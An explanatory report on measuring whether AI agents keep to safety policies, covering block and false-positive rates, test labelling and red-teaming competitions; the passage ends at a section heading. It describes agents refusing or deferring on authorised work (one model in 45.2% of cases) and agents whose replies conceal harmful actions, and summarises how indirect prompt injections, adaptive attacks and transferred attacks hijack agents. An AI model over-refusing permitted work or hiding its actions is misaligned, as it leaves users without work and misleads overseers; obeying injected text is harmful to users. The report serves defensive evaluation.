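# Measuring whether AI agents keep to safety policies under attack: block rates, false positives and their trade-off

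## Background: agents, policies, attacks and the four possible outcomes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account. Agents read text written by strangers and can act on it. Developers therefore give an agent a safety policy, a set of written rules about what it may do, and test whether it keeps to those rules when someone tries to make it break them. Published results mostly report two percentages, the share of violations that the system stops and the share of legitimate activity that it stops by mistake. Researchers do not always calculate these percentages the same way, so a figure such as "95% blocked" is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

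### Agents and their policies

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. This definition covers coding agents, agents that browse the open web, and assistants that run code and connect to other companies' services. They all run much the same loop. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the model produces output, the surrounding software uses it to call a tool, and the result goes back into the model's input as context for the next step. An agent paying an invoice might search a mailbox, open an attachment, read an account number and call a payment tool, with no human looking at the steps in between.

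*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which fetch information (such as reading an email), from action tools, which have effects outside the agent (such as sending or deleting one). In the paper's attacks, the hostile text comes in through a retrieval tool, and the violation happens when the agent uses an action tool.

A policy states which actions the agent may take, for whom and under what conditions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that lets an agent issue a refund while it holds an active delegation, but not once someone has revoked that delegation. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples. A research agent may open only text files in certain folders, and only between 07:33 and 20:25. An email tool may send only to addresses at the organisation's own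 domain.

Checking these rules takes different amounts of information. A program can check the email rule by looking at one argument of one tool call. The refund rule is harder to check because, of two calls with the same customer and amount, one can comply and the other break the rule, depending on a record stored elsewhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) provides useful terms for describing permissions. A user's authority is everything the user may access or do. A grant gives the agent part of that authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent that is allowed to open a document may still lack permission to forward it.

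### Direct and indirect attacks

An adversarial prompt is text written to make an agent break its policy. In a direct attack, the text arrives in the user's instructions. In an indirect attack, a third party hides it in content that the agent will read during a task, such as a web page, a file or the result of a tool call. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that lead the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Indirect attacks can work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST points out, so nothing in the input reliably distinguishes the user's request from instructions hidden in an email.

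Organizations use the term "prompt injection" differently. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for both kinds of attack, while OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses it only for instructions placed in external content. The narrower sense is more useful when the two kinds need to be measured separately. NIST's technical blog *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes an agent to take harmful actions.

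The right response depends on whether the attack is direct or indirect. In a plain direct attack, the request itself is illegitimate, so refusing all of it harms nobody. An indirect attack is planted inside a legitimate task, and the user, who is often the person harmed, still wants that task done. Ideally the agent ignores the planted text and finishes the task. Aborting the run prevents the violation but leaves the user's task undone. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) counts derailed tasks separately, since an attack can derail the user's task even when it misses its own goal.

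The damage of that second sort can be large. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, attacked eight web agents on nine simulated websites. The attacks reached their goal in 20.4% of runs on average, and the agents' completion of their users' own tasks fell from 61.9% without attacks to 44.4% with them. (Their direct attacks are a hybrid, with hostile text appended to a genuine request, so a user's task was at stake there too.)

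Many tests cover only one of the two kinds. Sequeira and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy, and so does Shaw (2026) in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. Their results therefore don't measure what happens when the user is the attacker.

### Where a system can stop a violation

The model itself may refuse to go along with an attack. Some developers train models to do this by rewarding them for prioritizing security, or by teaching them which instructions take precedence when a user or third party contradicts the developer. No safeguard outside the model is involved, and a log of the run may show only that the agent carried on with its work.

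Everything else is a guardrail, a check outside the agent's own reasoning. One kind is a text filter, a classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs and withholds whatever looks like an attack. Some attacks are hard for it to recognize. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which leaves no telltale string for a filter to find.

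The other sort is a permission check, which compares a proposed tool call with the policy before the call runs. It allows or blocks the call regardless of how the attacker phrased the text that led to it. The check may be a fixed rule, a second model that reviews the call, or a request for the user's confirmation, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through such requests without reading them. A permission check also misses any harmful call that its rule allows. For example, the rule about the organisation's own domain stops a leak to a stranger but not an injected message to a colleague.

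### The outcome table

Suppose someone has already labelled every test case as either a violation or legitimate. The system then blocks or allows each case, which gives four possible outcomes. In the table, "positive" means only that the system blocked the case.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Legitimate | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

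Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- Block rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − block rate
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Block rate and miss rate use only the top row, and the false-positive rate uses only the bottom row. Adding a thousand harmless cases to a test therefore doesn't change the block rate. Precision, the share of blocks that stopped a real violation, uses the "blocked" column, which includes cases from both rows, so it depends on how common violations are in the test. Precision measured in a test with many attacks will not apply to ordinary use, where attacks are rarer.

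The literature has many other names for these quantities, and some of them hide a change of denominator.

| Name in the literature | Nearest term | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, sensitivity, true-positive rate | Block rate | Whether the denominator holds violations or all attacks |
| False-negative rate, false acceptance rate | Miss rate | The same |
| Harmful compliance | A miss by the model itself | Whether the model only agreed or also acted |
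| False rejection rate, false denial rate | False-positive rate | Whether it includes tasks that failed for other reasons |
| Over-refusal | A false positive by the model itself | Whether the refused request was really legitimate |
| Defence success rate | One minus attack success rate | Whether it credits the guardrail with attacks the agent ignored |

Abaev and colleagues, for example, report a false acceptance rate of 10% (2 of 20 bad cases let through) and a false rejection rate of 10% (8 of 80 good cases stopped). They compare these to attack success rate and false-positive rate, respectively. The comparison to attack success rate is valid only if every bad case in the test would be a violation when nothing stops it, which is not true of most agents.

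Even "false-positive rate" has more than one meaning. Sequeira and colleagues count the legitimate runs that their system did not allow. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, count the legitimate runs in which their guard raised an alert. With GLM-5.2, one of the models they tested, the rate was 27.9%, yet task completion fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%, because the guard usually stops a single operation and lets the agent find another way. Under Sequeira and colleagues' definition, a rate of 27.9% would mean that the system did not allow more than a quarter of legitimate runs.

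### Why attack success is not one minus the block rate

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks against an agent with a guardrail. In 800 of them, the agent ignores the hostile text. In the other 200, it attempts a violation, and the guardrail stops 150. Of the 50 attempts that get past the guardrail, 40 succeed and 10 fail, perhaps because the agent got an address wrong or ran out of steps.

The guardrail's block rate is 150/200, or 75%, and its miss rate is 25%. The attack success rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. Both describe the same runs. Subtracting the block rate from one gives 25%, more than six times the true attack success rate, because the miss rate leaves out the 800 attacks that the agent ignored and counts the 10 violations that fizzled. Written out:

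Attack success rate = share of attacks that lead to an attempt × miss rate × share of missed attempts that complete = 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.04

The guardrail controls only the middle factor. If the same guardrail is used with a more susceptible agent, one that attempts a violation in 900 of the 1,000 attacks, attack success rises to 18% while the block rate stays at 75%. With an agent that attempts a violation in only 50 attacks, a worse guardrail that blocks half of the attempts gives an attack success of 2%. Anyone choosing between these guardrails by attack success alone would pick the worse one.

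When an agent never attempts a violation, its attack success rate is 0% and a guardrail's block rate is undefined, because there are no violations to divide by. Shaw describes such a case, in which an open model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. Shaw's test software therefore records each blocked call, to distinguish attacks the defence stopped from attacks the agent never attempted.

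Kashyap and colleagues show how much this matters with real systems. They put one guard, which watches what an agent's processes do in the operating system, behind four models. Their defence success rate is one minus the attack success rate, so a run counts as defended if the guard stopped the harmful action or the agent declined to take it. An attack scenario counts as successful if any of its five runs succeeded. The last column below shows the fall in attack success divided by its starting value.

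| Model | Attack success without guard | With guard | Defence success rate | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 35% |

The guard removed 60% of the successful attacks on GPT-5.1 and 35% of those on GLM-5.2. The two models have about the same defence success with the guard only because GLM-5.2 resisted more attacks without it. Claude Opus 4.7's perfect score is mostly due to the model itself, which withstood 91.9% of the attacks without the guard. The last column measures the guard's effect only roughly, since it compares two separate sets of runs.

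Sequeira and colleagues avoid the problem through their choice of denominator. They collected 2,081 runs in which an injection had succeeded with no defence in place, then replayed those runs through their system. The better of their two designs blocked 96.8% of them, averaged over seven agents. This is a block rate in the strict sense, because every run in the denominator had ended in a real violation. It does not measure how often attacks succeed against undefended agents.

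### Why neither rate means anything alone

If the invented test also includes 1,000 legitimate tasks and the guardrail blocks 20 of them, the table has 150 true positives, 50 false negatives, 20 false positives and 980 true negatives. The false-positive rate is 20/1,000, or 2%, and precision is 150/170, or about 88%. The table excludes the 800 attacks that the agent ignored.

A guardrail's block rate and false-positive rate should be reported together, as in "a 75% block rate at a 2% false-positive rate", because a trivial system can achieve a perfect score on either one alone. A guardrail that blocks everything has a block rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%, and one that blocks nothing scores 0% on both. Useful systems lie in between. Many have a threshold that can be adjusted to block more violations, usually with more false positives, and plotting the two rates across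 thresholds gives an ROC curve.

Real guardrails can come close to these extremes. Jing and colleagues tested guardrails on 80 forbidden and 80 lawful requests, so a guardrail that always gives the same answer fails half the cases. The same operations appear in both groups. Qwen3Guard, a classifier for harmful content, let through all 80 lawful requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, a block rate of 10%.

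The opposite failure turned up when a small general model, Qwen3.5-9B, reviewed requests in two different output formats. Both formats had a block rate of 100%, so that figure alone would not have distinguished them, but 71 of the 80 lawful requests went ahead with the first format and only 10 with the second. In the second format, the model often gave answers that the software could not read, and the software blocked the request whenever this happened. Unreadable answers accounted for 58 of the format's 80 correct blocks, and the model actually decided to refuse in only 22.

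Both kinds of error cause harm. If a guardrail misses a violation, the agent can move money or leak private data before anyone notices. A false positive holds up legitimate work and can also weaken security later. Jing and colleagues note that users who face repeated false denials may turn the guardrail off or grant the agent broader permissions.

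## Turning a policy into labelled test cases

To fill in the outcome table above, a tester must first label every case as a violation or a legitimate request. This takes judgement, because a policy is written in general terms and a test case is one request in one situation. If the labels are wrong, the block rate and false-positive rate will both be wrong, however carefully the tester counts.

### From a written rule to a pair of cases

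Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, set out a procedure for testing office agents, which look up company records and act on them for employees. One of their examples is an agent that pays invoices. In outline, the steps are:

1. Choose a rule. The agent may pay a new recipient only if the company has verified that recipient.
2. Write a situation in which the rule matters. An employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient.
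3. Find the one fact that decides the case and put it where the agent has to look for it. Here it is the recipient's verification status, which sits in a company record and not in the request.
4. Make two versions of the situation that differ only in that fact. If the recipient passed verification, the label is "allowed", and if not, it is "forbidden".
5. Run a known correct solution through both versions to confirm that the scoring works.

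In the main set of 100 tasks, the decision most often depends on whether the agent has the right record or person (26 tasks) or whether the person concerned has consented (21). In other tasks, it depends on how far an authorisation extends or which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

If every payment in a test is forbidden and every calendar lookup is allowed, a guardrail can get a perfect score by blocking all payments. Including both allowed and forbidden versions of each action prevents this, because a guardrail that blocks all payments would then be marked wrong on the allowed ones.

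The correct label can also depend on who wrote something. In an example from *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to carry out the action items in a memo, and the memo asks for a client's contact list to be sent to a member of staff. A header added by the software names the memo's author and shows whether the software could verify that person. The agent should send the list if the author is a verified colleague, but not if the author is an unverified outsider. These labels rest on the paper's stated assumption that a verified colleague may give the agent tasks. A company with a stricter policy would label sending the list as forbidden in both cases.

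Siu and colleagues gave 135 such pairs to ten models and counted a pair as passed only when the model handled both halves correctly. Models passed 5.8% of pairs when the software did not show them the deciding fact, and 49% when it showed both the author's status and the permissions in force. The 5.8% is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because the two halves looked identical to them and only random variation could produce a pass. Before blaming a model for a low score, a tester should check that the model received the fact that determines the label.

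Whoever writes the labels must also decide what counts as an action. Zhao and Lin treat opening a confidential record without permission as a violation, even if the agent then refuses the payment. Under that rule, the two best of their 11 model configurations score almost the same, with GPT 6.2 Astra passing 59.8% of pairs and Gemini 4 Neon 59.3%. Neon never made a forbidden payment or any other forbidden change, but it opened protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden versions. If those reads did not count as violations, Neon would pass 92.7% of pairs and Astra 64.8%.

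### One operation under four sets of permissions

Jing and colleagues applied the same idea to guardrails in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, the October 2026 study behind the refund rule quoted earlier. They wrote 50 scenarios. Each fixes one complete operation, down to the amount and the recipient, and places it in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. Only the evidence of permission changes. One of their requests is a $75 refund under a delegation that covers refunds up to $100. Four contexts for that refund might look like this (the first is theirs, the others are invented):

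| Evidence about permission | Label |
|---|---|
| An active delegation covers refunds up to $100 | Allowed |
| The delegation has expired, but a manager with authority has approved this refund | Allowed |
| An active delegation covers refunds up to $50 | Forbidden |
| The manager revoked the $100 delegation an hour ago | Forbidden |

The two lawful contexts often grant permission by different routes, so a guardrail that recognizes only one route will block legitimate work.

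Three annotators with security experience labelled all 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186. They then discussed the other 14, which changed the majority label in three. The initial agreement was high, but each annotator saw the four contexts of a scenario side by side, which makes it easier to spot the difference that decides the label. Jing and colleagues also point out that people who work in medicine, law or finance might read some of the policies differently.

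They set aside ten scenarios for checking the software and tested on the other 40, which gave 160 inputs. Eight guardrails classified these inputs. Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Nemotron received the policy in their prompts. GPT-OSS Safeguard, Granite Guardian, PolicyGuard and the self-check from NeMo Guardrails each have their own way of receiving a policy. Qwen3Guard, which applies fixed categories of harmful content, served as a control.

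| Guardrail | Forbidden requests blocked (of 80) | Lawful requests blocked (of 80) | Unusable outputs (of 160) | Scenarios with all four right (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| NeMo self-check | 66 | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| Granite Guardian | 63 | 11 | 0 | 20 |
| PolicyGuard | 33 | 34 | 67 | 0 |
| Nemotron | 22 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
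| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last column is stricter than either rate because it counts only the scenarios in which the model handled all four contexts correctly. Qwen3.5-9B blocked 92.5% of the forbidden requests at a false-positive rate of 19%, but it got all four contexts right in only 25 of the 40 scenarios.

Jing and colleagues included unusable outputs, which block the request, in every denominator, but also counted them separately from real decisions. PolicyGuard blocked 67 requests and produced 67 unusable outputs, so all its blocks were formatting failures. Its block rate is 41% if unusable outputs count as blocks and 0% if only real decisions count.

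Stronger models have the problem too. In three repeated runs, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B, with its extended reasoning switched off, to write out its findings and evidence. It blocked between 29 and 35 of the 80 lawful requests. When they kept the same prompt but forced the output into a valid format, it blocked only five or six.

When a policy is written in a formal language, a program can compute the labels, so no annotator is needed. Jing and colleagues took 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide who may access what, and used 1,215 of them for testing. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied ten of 767 permitted ones. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which made no errors on the annotated cases, failed to approve 179 of the permitted requests, or 23%. One was a woman's request to see an expense claim she had submitted.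 The policy gives submitters that access indirectly, through the role of editor.

The formal set also contains 24 pairs of cases in which the same question has opposite correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B got both answers right in 23 pairs, Safeguard in 20 and Qwen3.5-9B in four. Requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each request would have prevented Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval, but it would also have rejected 171 lawful requests.

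### Cases written from regulations

Expert labelling is slow, and most organisations' rules are not in a formal language. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole path from policy document to test case. Its software collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and human resources. A language model then listed the actions that each document prohibits, split compound rules into single ones and merged duplicates, leaving more than 1,000 rules.

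The finance rules come from five documents by bodies such as the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. The model searched these documents for situations where someone could ask an AI system to help with misconduct such as insider trading, money laundering or falsified audit records, and skipped routine compliance advice. The legal rules draw on guidance from the American Bar Association, several state bars and the UK judiciary, and cover matters such as forged documents and fabricated evidence.

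For each rule, a language model with little safety training wrote texts that break it. A second prompt was then used to request the smallest edit that would make each text safe, for example by turning a request to commit fraud into one about preventing it. This produced more than 100,000 texts in which safe and unsafe examples closely resemble each other.

Each text is labelled according to the instruction that produced it, so a text that was meant to break a rule but doesn't can still enter the set as a violation. The cases are also texts rather than tool calls, so they test whether a guardrail recognizes a request for wrongdoing but do little to test whether it can determine if a particular employee may make a particular payment.

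Kang and colleagues ran 19 guardrails on the set, and the results varied widely. In finance, the 3B version of Granite Guardian caught 86% of the unsafe texts and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. In law, the figures were 74% and 0.3%. Such low scores may mean that the rules fall outside the categories a guardrail was built for, as with Qwen3Guard above.

A high block rate could be just as misleading. LlamaGuard 2 had the highest block rate on unsafe legal texts, 86.6%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and block rate, was only 62.2%. These figures imply a precision of about 49%. If the legal texts are evenly split between safe and unsafe, as the pairing is meant to ensure, LlamaGuard 2 also flagged about nine in ten of the safe ones.

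Larger guardrails were not reliably better. The smaller version of LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 score than the larger version, which is eight times its size. Most guardrails did better on whole conversations than on single requests. Kang and colleagues describe the guardrails as conservative, meaning reluctant to flag. On social media rules, the average block rate was 48% and average precision was 70%. The guardrails were therefore conservative only in a loose sense, since on average 30% of the texts they flagged were safe.

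### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

Some well-known test sets contain mislabelled cases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 prompts, published by Junjie Chu and colleagues in 2024, that were each supposed to break the usage policies of major AI providers. Some models answered up to half of them without any attack, which could mean that the models were unsafe or that the prompts were harmless.

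Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activity with the text of OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly harmless prompts. The policy prohibited political campaigning, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. The clear violation was a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. One borderline prompt was a request for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, which might break the policy if the scripts addressed a particular group but probably not if they were generic. One harmless prompt was a request for help with posts promoting a campaign, without naming the campaign or its issues. In the published example, the model responded with a request for more information.

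Many of the prompts also begin with "Can you", which a model can reasonably interpret as a question about its abilities. If it truthfully answers "yes", that counts as a successful attack. Chu and colleagues reported attack success above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Chouldechova and colleagues reject the conclusion that the models were especially weak there.

It is easy to work out what such labels do to a block rate. Let *m* be the share of supposed violations that are really harmless, and assume that a guardrail treats them like any other harmless case. Then:

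Measured block rate = (1 − *m*) × true block rate + *m* × true false-positive rate

If two in ten of the prompts labelled as violations are actually harmless, a guardrail with a true block rate of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 5% would have a measured block rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%. A guardrail with the same true block rate but a false-positive rate of 60% would score 84%. The first guardrail scores lower because it correctly allows more of the harmless prompts, which are counted as missed violations.

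The opposite mistake distorts the other rate. If one in ten supposedly legitimate cases is really a violation, the first guardrail's measured false-positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%, nearly three times the true figure. A guardrail that missed more violations would look better. (Errors by the judge who scores the runs distort results in much the same way.)

### Cases without a clear answer

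Correcting the two harmless prompts still leaves the seven borderline ones. A hypothetical set of 100 prompts in the same proportions can show how much their treatment matters. It has 10 clear violations, 70 borderline cases and 20 harmless prompts. In this example, a guardrail blocks 9 of the violations, 35 of the borderline cases and 1 of the harmless prompts.

| Treatment of the borderline cases | Block rate | False-positive rate |
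|---|---|---|
| Count them as violations | 44/80 = 55% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Count them as legitimate | 9/10 = 90% | 36/90 = 40% |
| Drop them | 9/10 = 90% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Score them separately | 9/10 = 90% | 1/20 = 5%, with 50% of borderline cases blocked |

Dropping the borderline cases gives the most flattering block and false-positive rates but discards most of the test cases. Scoring them separately seems the better default, because it gives the same two rates and also shows that the guardrail blocked half of the borderline requests. There must then be enough clear cases to support a percentage, and ten violations are too few.

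When only a few cases are doubtful, keeping or dropping them hardly affects the results. Jing and colleagues reported results with and without two contexts in which the lawful label depends on how one reads an approval. All eight guardrails had allowed both, so dropping them changes only the denominator of the false-positive rate. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate goes from 15/80 (18.8%) to 15/78 (19.2%).

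Test writers can fix some ambiguity before the test. A prompt that leaves it unclear whether a campaign is political needs rewriting. If the policy itself is unclear, for example about how much help counts as "facilitating" a forbidden activity, the policy's owner has to settle the question.

A tester can also allow a third answer, such as asking the user or passing the case to a person. Whether that answer is correct depends on whether the agent could have found out more by itself. In Zhao and Lin's tasks, the company's records almost always show whether the action is allowed, so the label stays "allowed" or "forbidden", and an agent that answers "unknown" has not looked far enough. An agent that defers on authorised work fails the task. GPT 6.2 Sol explicitly refused or deferred in 45.2% of the authorised versions.

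Some cases cannot be settled from the available data, however closely an agent examines it. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested agents that match columns from different medical datasets. One column records diagnoses as 0 or 1, and nothing documents which number means schizophrenia. The agent can accept a proposed match, try to repair it, abstain or escalate, and the answer key gives both the right meaning and the right action. One model, Gemma4-12B, agreed with the key on the meaning in 87% of 230 cases and on the action in 83%. When the proposed match was hidden, it agreed on the meaning in 86% of cases but on the action in only 41%. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues expanded the key using fixed rules and had no outside expert review it, so they treat agreement with it as a sign of consistency, not correctness.

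An agent may also ask the user before acting, and evaluators have to decide how to count those questions. Suppose an agent faces 100 violations and 100 legitimate requests. It refuses 70 of the violations, asks the user about 20 and carries out 10. Of the legitimate requests, it refuses 5, asks about 15 and carries out 80. Counting questions as blocks gives a block rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, while counting them as permission gives 70% and 5%. The first method suits a user who reads each question and turns down the bad requests, although it treats every question about legitimate work as a full refusal. The second suits a user who approves everything. Publishing the numbers of refusals, questions and completed requests separately lets readers apply the assumption that fits their users.

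Asking for human review can be the right answer even when it leaves the data unusable. In one of the medical datasets, the check that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues placed behind Gemma4-12B held back the diagnosis column for review, which left none of the 157 rows usable. The proposed match agreed with the diagnoses already in use on every row. Holding it back was correct under a policy that requires documented evidence, but someone labelling the case by its outcome would have recorded a false positive.

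## Choosing the attacks and the number of attempts

The labels define which actions would be violations. To test whether an attacker can push an agent into them, a tester also has to choose the adversarial prompts and the number of attempts the attacker gets. Both choices have a large effect on the result. VentureBeat lists attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, without extra safeguards. In a coding environment, the rate was 0% with 200 attempts. For an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, it was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

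### Four sources of attacks

The cheapest source of attacks is a fixed list that someone wrote in advance and the tester runs unchanged on every system. A tester can also transfer attacks by replaying those that worked on one model against another. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, revises the attack based on how the tested system responds. In a competition, hundreds of people attack the same systems for prize money.

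| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Whether a new version handles known attacks better than the old one | Developers can train on it, and it ages |
| Transferred attacks | Whether models share a weakness | Misses attacks tailored to the tested system |
| Adaptive attacks | How hard the system is to break with a given budget | Depends on the attacker's skill and budget |
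| Human competition | Which attacks many inventive people find | Effort is uneven and hard to repeat |

The categories overlap. Competition organisers usually save the successful attacks as a benchmark, which is a fixed list, and running it on a new model is a transfer test.

### Why fixed lists overstate security

A list of attacks starts with ones that worked on some model at the time. Developers then train later models on those attacks, or on similar ones, and keep the defences that score well. Scores on the list improve each time, but resistance to other attacks may improve much less.

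Attacks can succeed far more often once attackers adapt to a defence. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to them, the rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve. In another study it cites, adaptive attackers with access to the models' internals succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight agent defences. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports a similar gap for Claude Code, a coding agent. All 720 scripted attempts failed, but a researcher's targeted attack then worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a few tries.

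*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes both off-the-shelf and adaptive attacks on agents hardened with a training method called PIPETTE. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Adaptive attackers, which rewrote their injections over around 250 tries, succeeded on up to 10% of 40 selected tasks. Adaptation accounts for only part of this difference, because the adaptive attackers had many more tries and the researchers chose those 40 tasks because they were easy to break on an unprotected model.

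A good result against an adaptive attacker doesn't prove that a system is secure. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36% of scenarios. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently used too few of its attempts on it.

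Adaptive tests can also be harsher than real life. The test attacker usually knows the user's task and can fail many times without being noticed, while most real attackers know little about the agent and risk detection with every attempt. An adaptive success rate therefore measures how hard the system is to break under stated conditions, not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

### Two public competitions

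The company Gray Swan AI ran the two largest public competitions on agents, with support from government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, which ran for a month in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) covers the second.

| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
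|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| What counted as success | A policy violation | Usually a harmful action plus a final reply that concealed it |

The success rates per attempt are almost equal, but comparing them doesn't measure progress between the two events, since the models, the attacks and the definition of success all changed.

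Participants in a 2025 red-teaming exercise tried to make agents leak private data, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions with simulated tools. They did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. All 22 models eventually broke their policies on every target behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

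Those two rates are part of an overall success rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the 3.4% in the table. The paper divides successes by user sessions rather than attempts, which probably explains most of the difference. The success rate in the 2026 data also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and the success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

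Dziemian and colleagues report the share of attempts that succeeded, which ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates are lower because an attack counts as successful only if the model's reply also conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply met the criteria in 23.7% of such cases, so its 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% figures are the ones to use for the rate of policy violations, hidden or not.

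Competition results also depend on where participants put their effort. They could switch freely between scenarios and anonymous models, and a few skilled people found a large share of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking still reflects the models, because most models had 130 to 160 attackers each and the number of attackers showed no clear relation to the success rate. They also call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, since participants could see the conversation and knew the exact target action. That claim seems too strong, because more skilled attackers could do better under the same rules, and participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate during the competition.

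### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues then sampled 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates measure something different from the competition rates, because every attack in the sample had already succeeded against at least one model.

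How well an attack carries over to other models depends on which model it first broke. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who develops attacks on a weak model and replays them on a strong one will therefore see few of them succeed, and could wrongly conclude that the strong model is secure.

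An attack that broke a model once does not always succeed when replayed against the same model. Against the Claude and GPT models, attacks succeeded again in at least half of the reruns. A single replay per attack therefore gives a noisy result.

Transfer tests are also biased against models that some of the attacks were developed on. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of these models, and 45% of the sampled attacks succeeded against it, compared with 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was not. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the attackers also had no chance to tailor their attacks to it.

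The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the 2025 competition, which contains 4,700 successful attacks, shows how quickly such a collection becomes outdated. In 2025, a single query from it produced violations on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART results because its models had scored at or near the maximum for robustness for several releases, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that it trained an automated attacker to find vulnerabilities at scale.

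Some of this improvement is real, since recent Claude models also have low attack success rates on newer collections of attacks. But once models block nearly every attack on a list, testers can no longer use it to find the remaining weaknesses. In a browser test, attackers still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, in 81 of 129 environments when it ran with extended thinking and without safeguards.

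### The chance of success within k attempts

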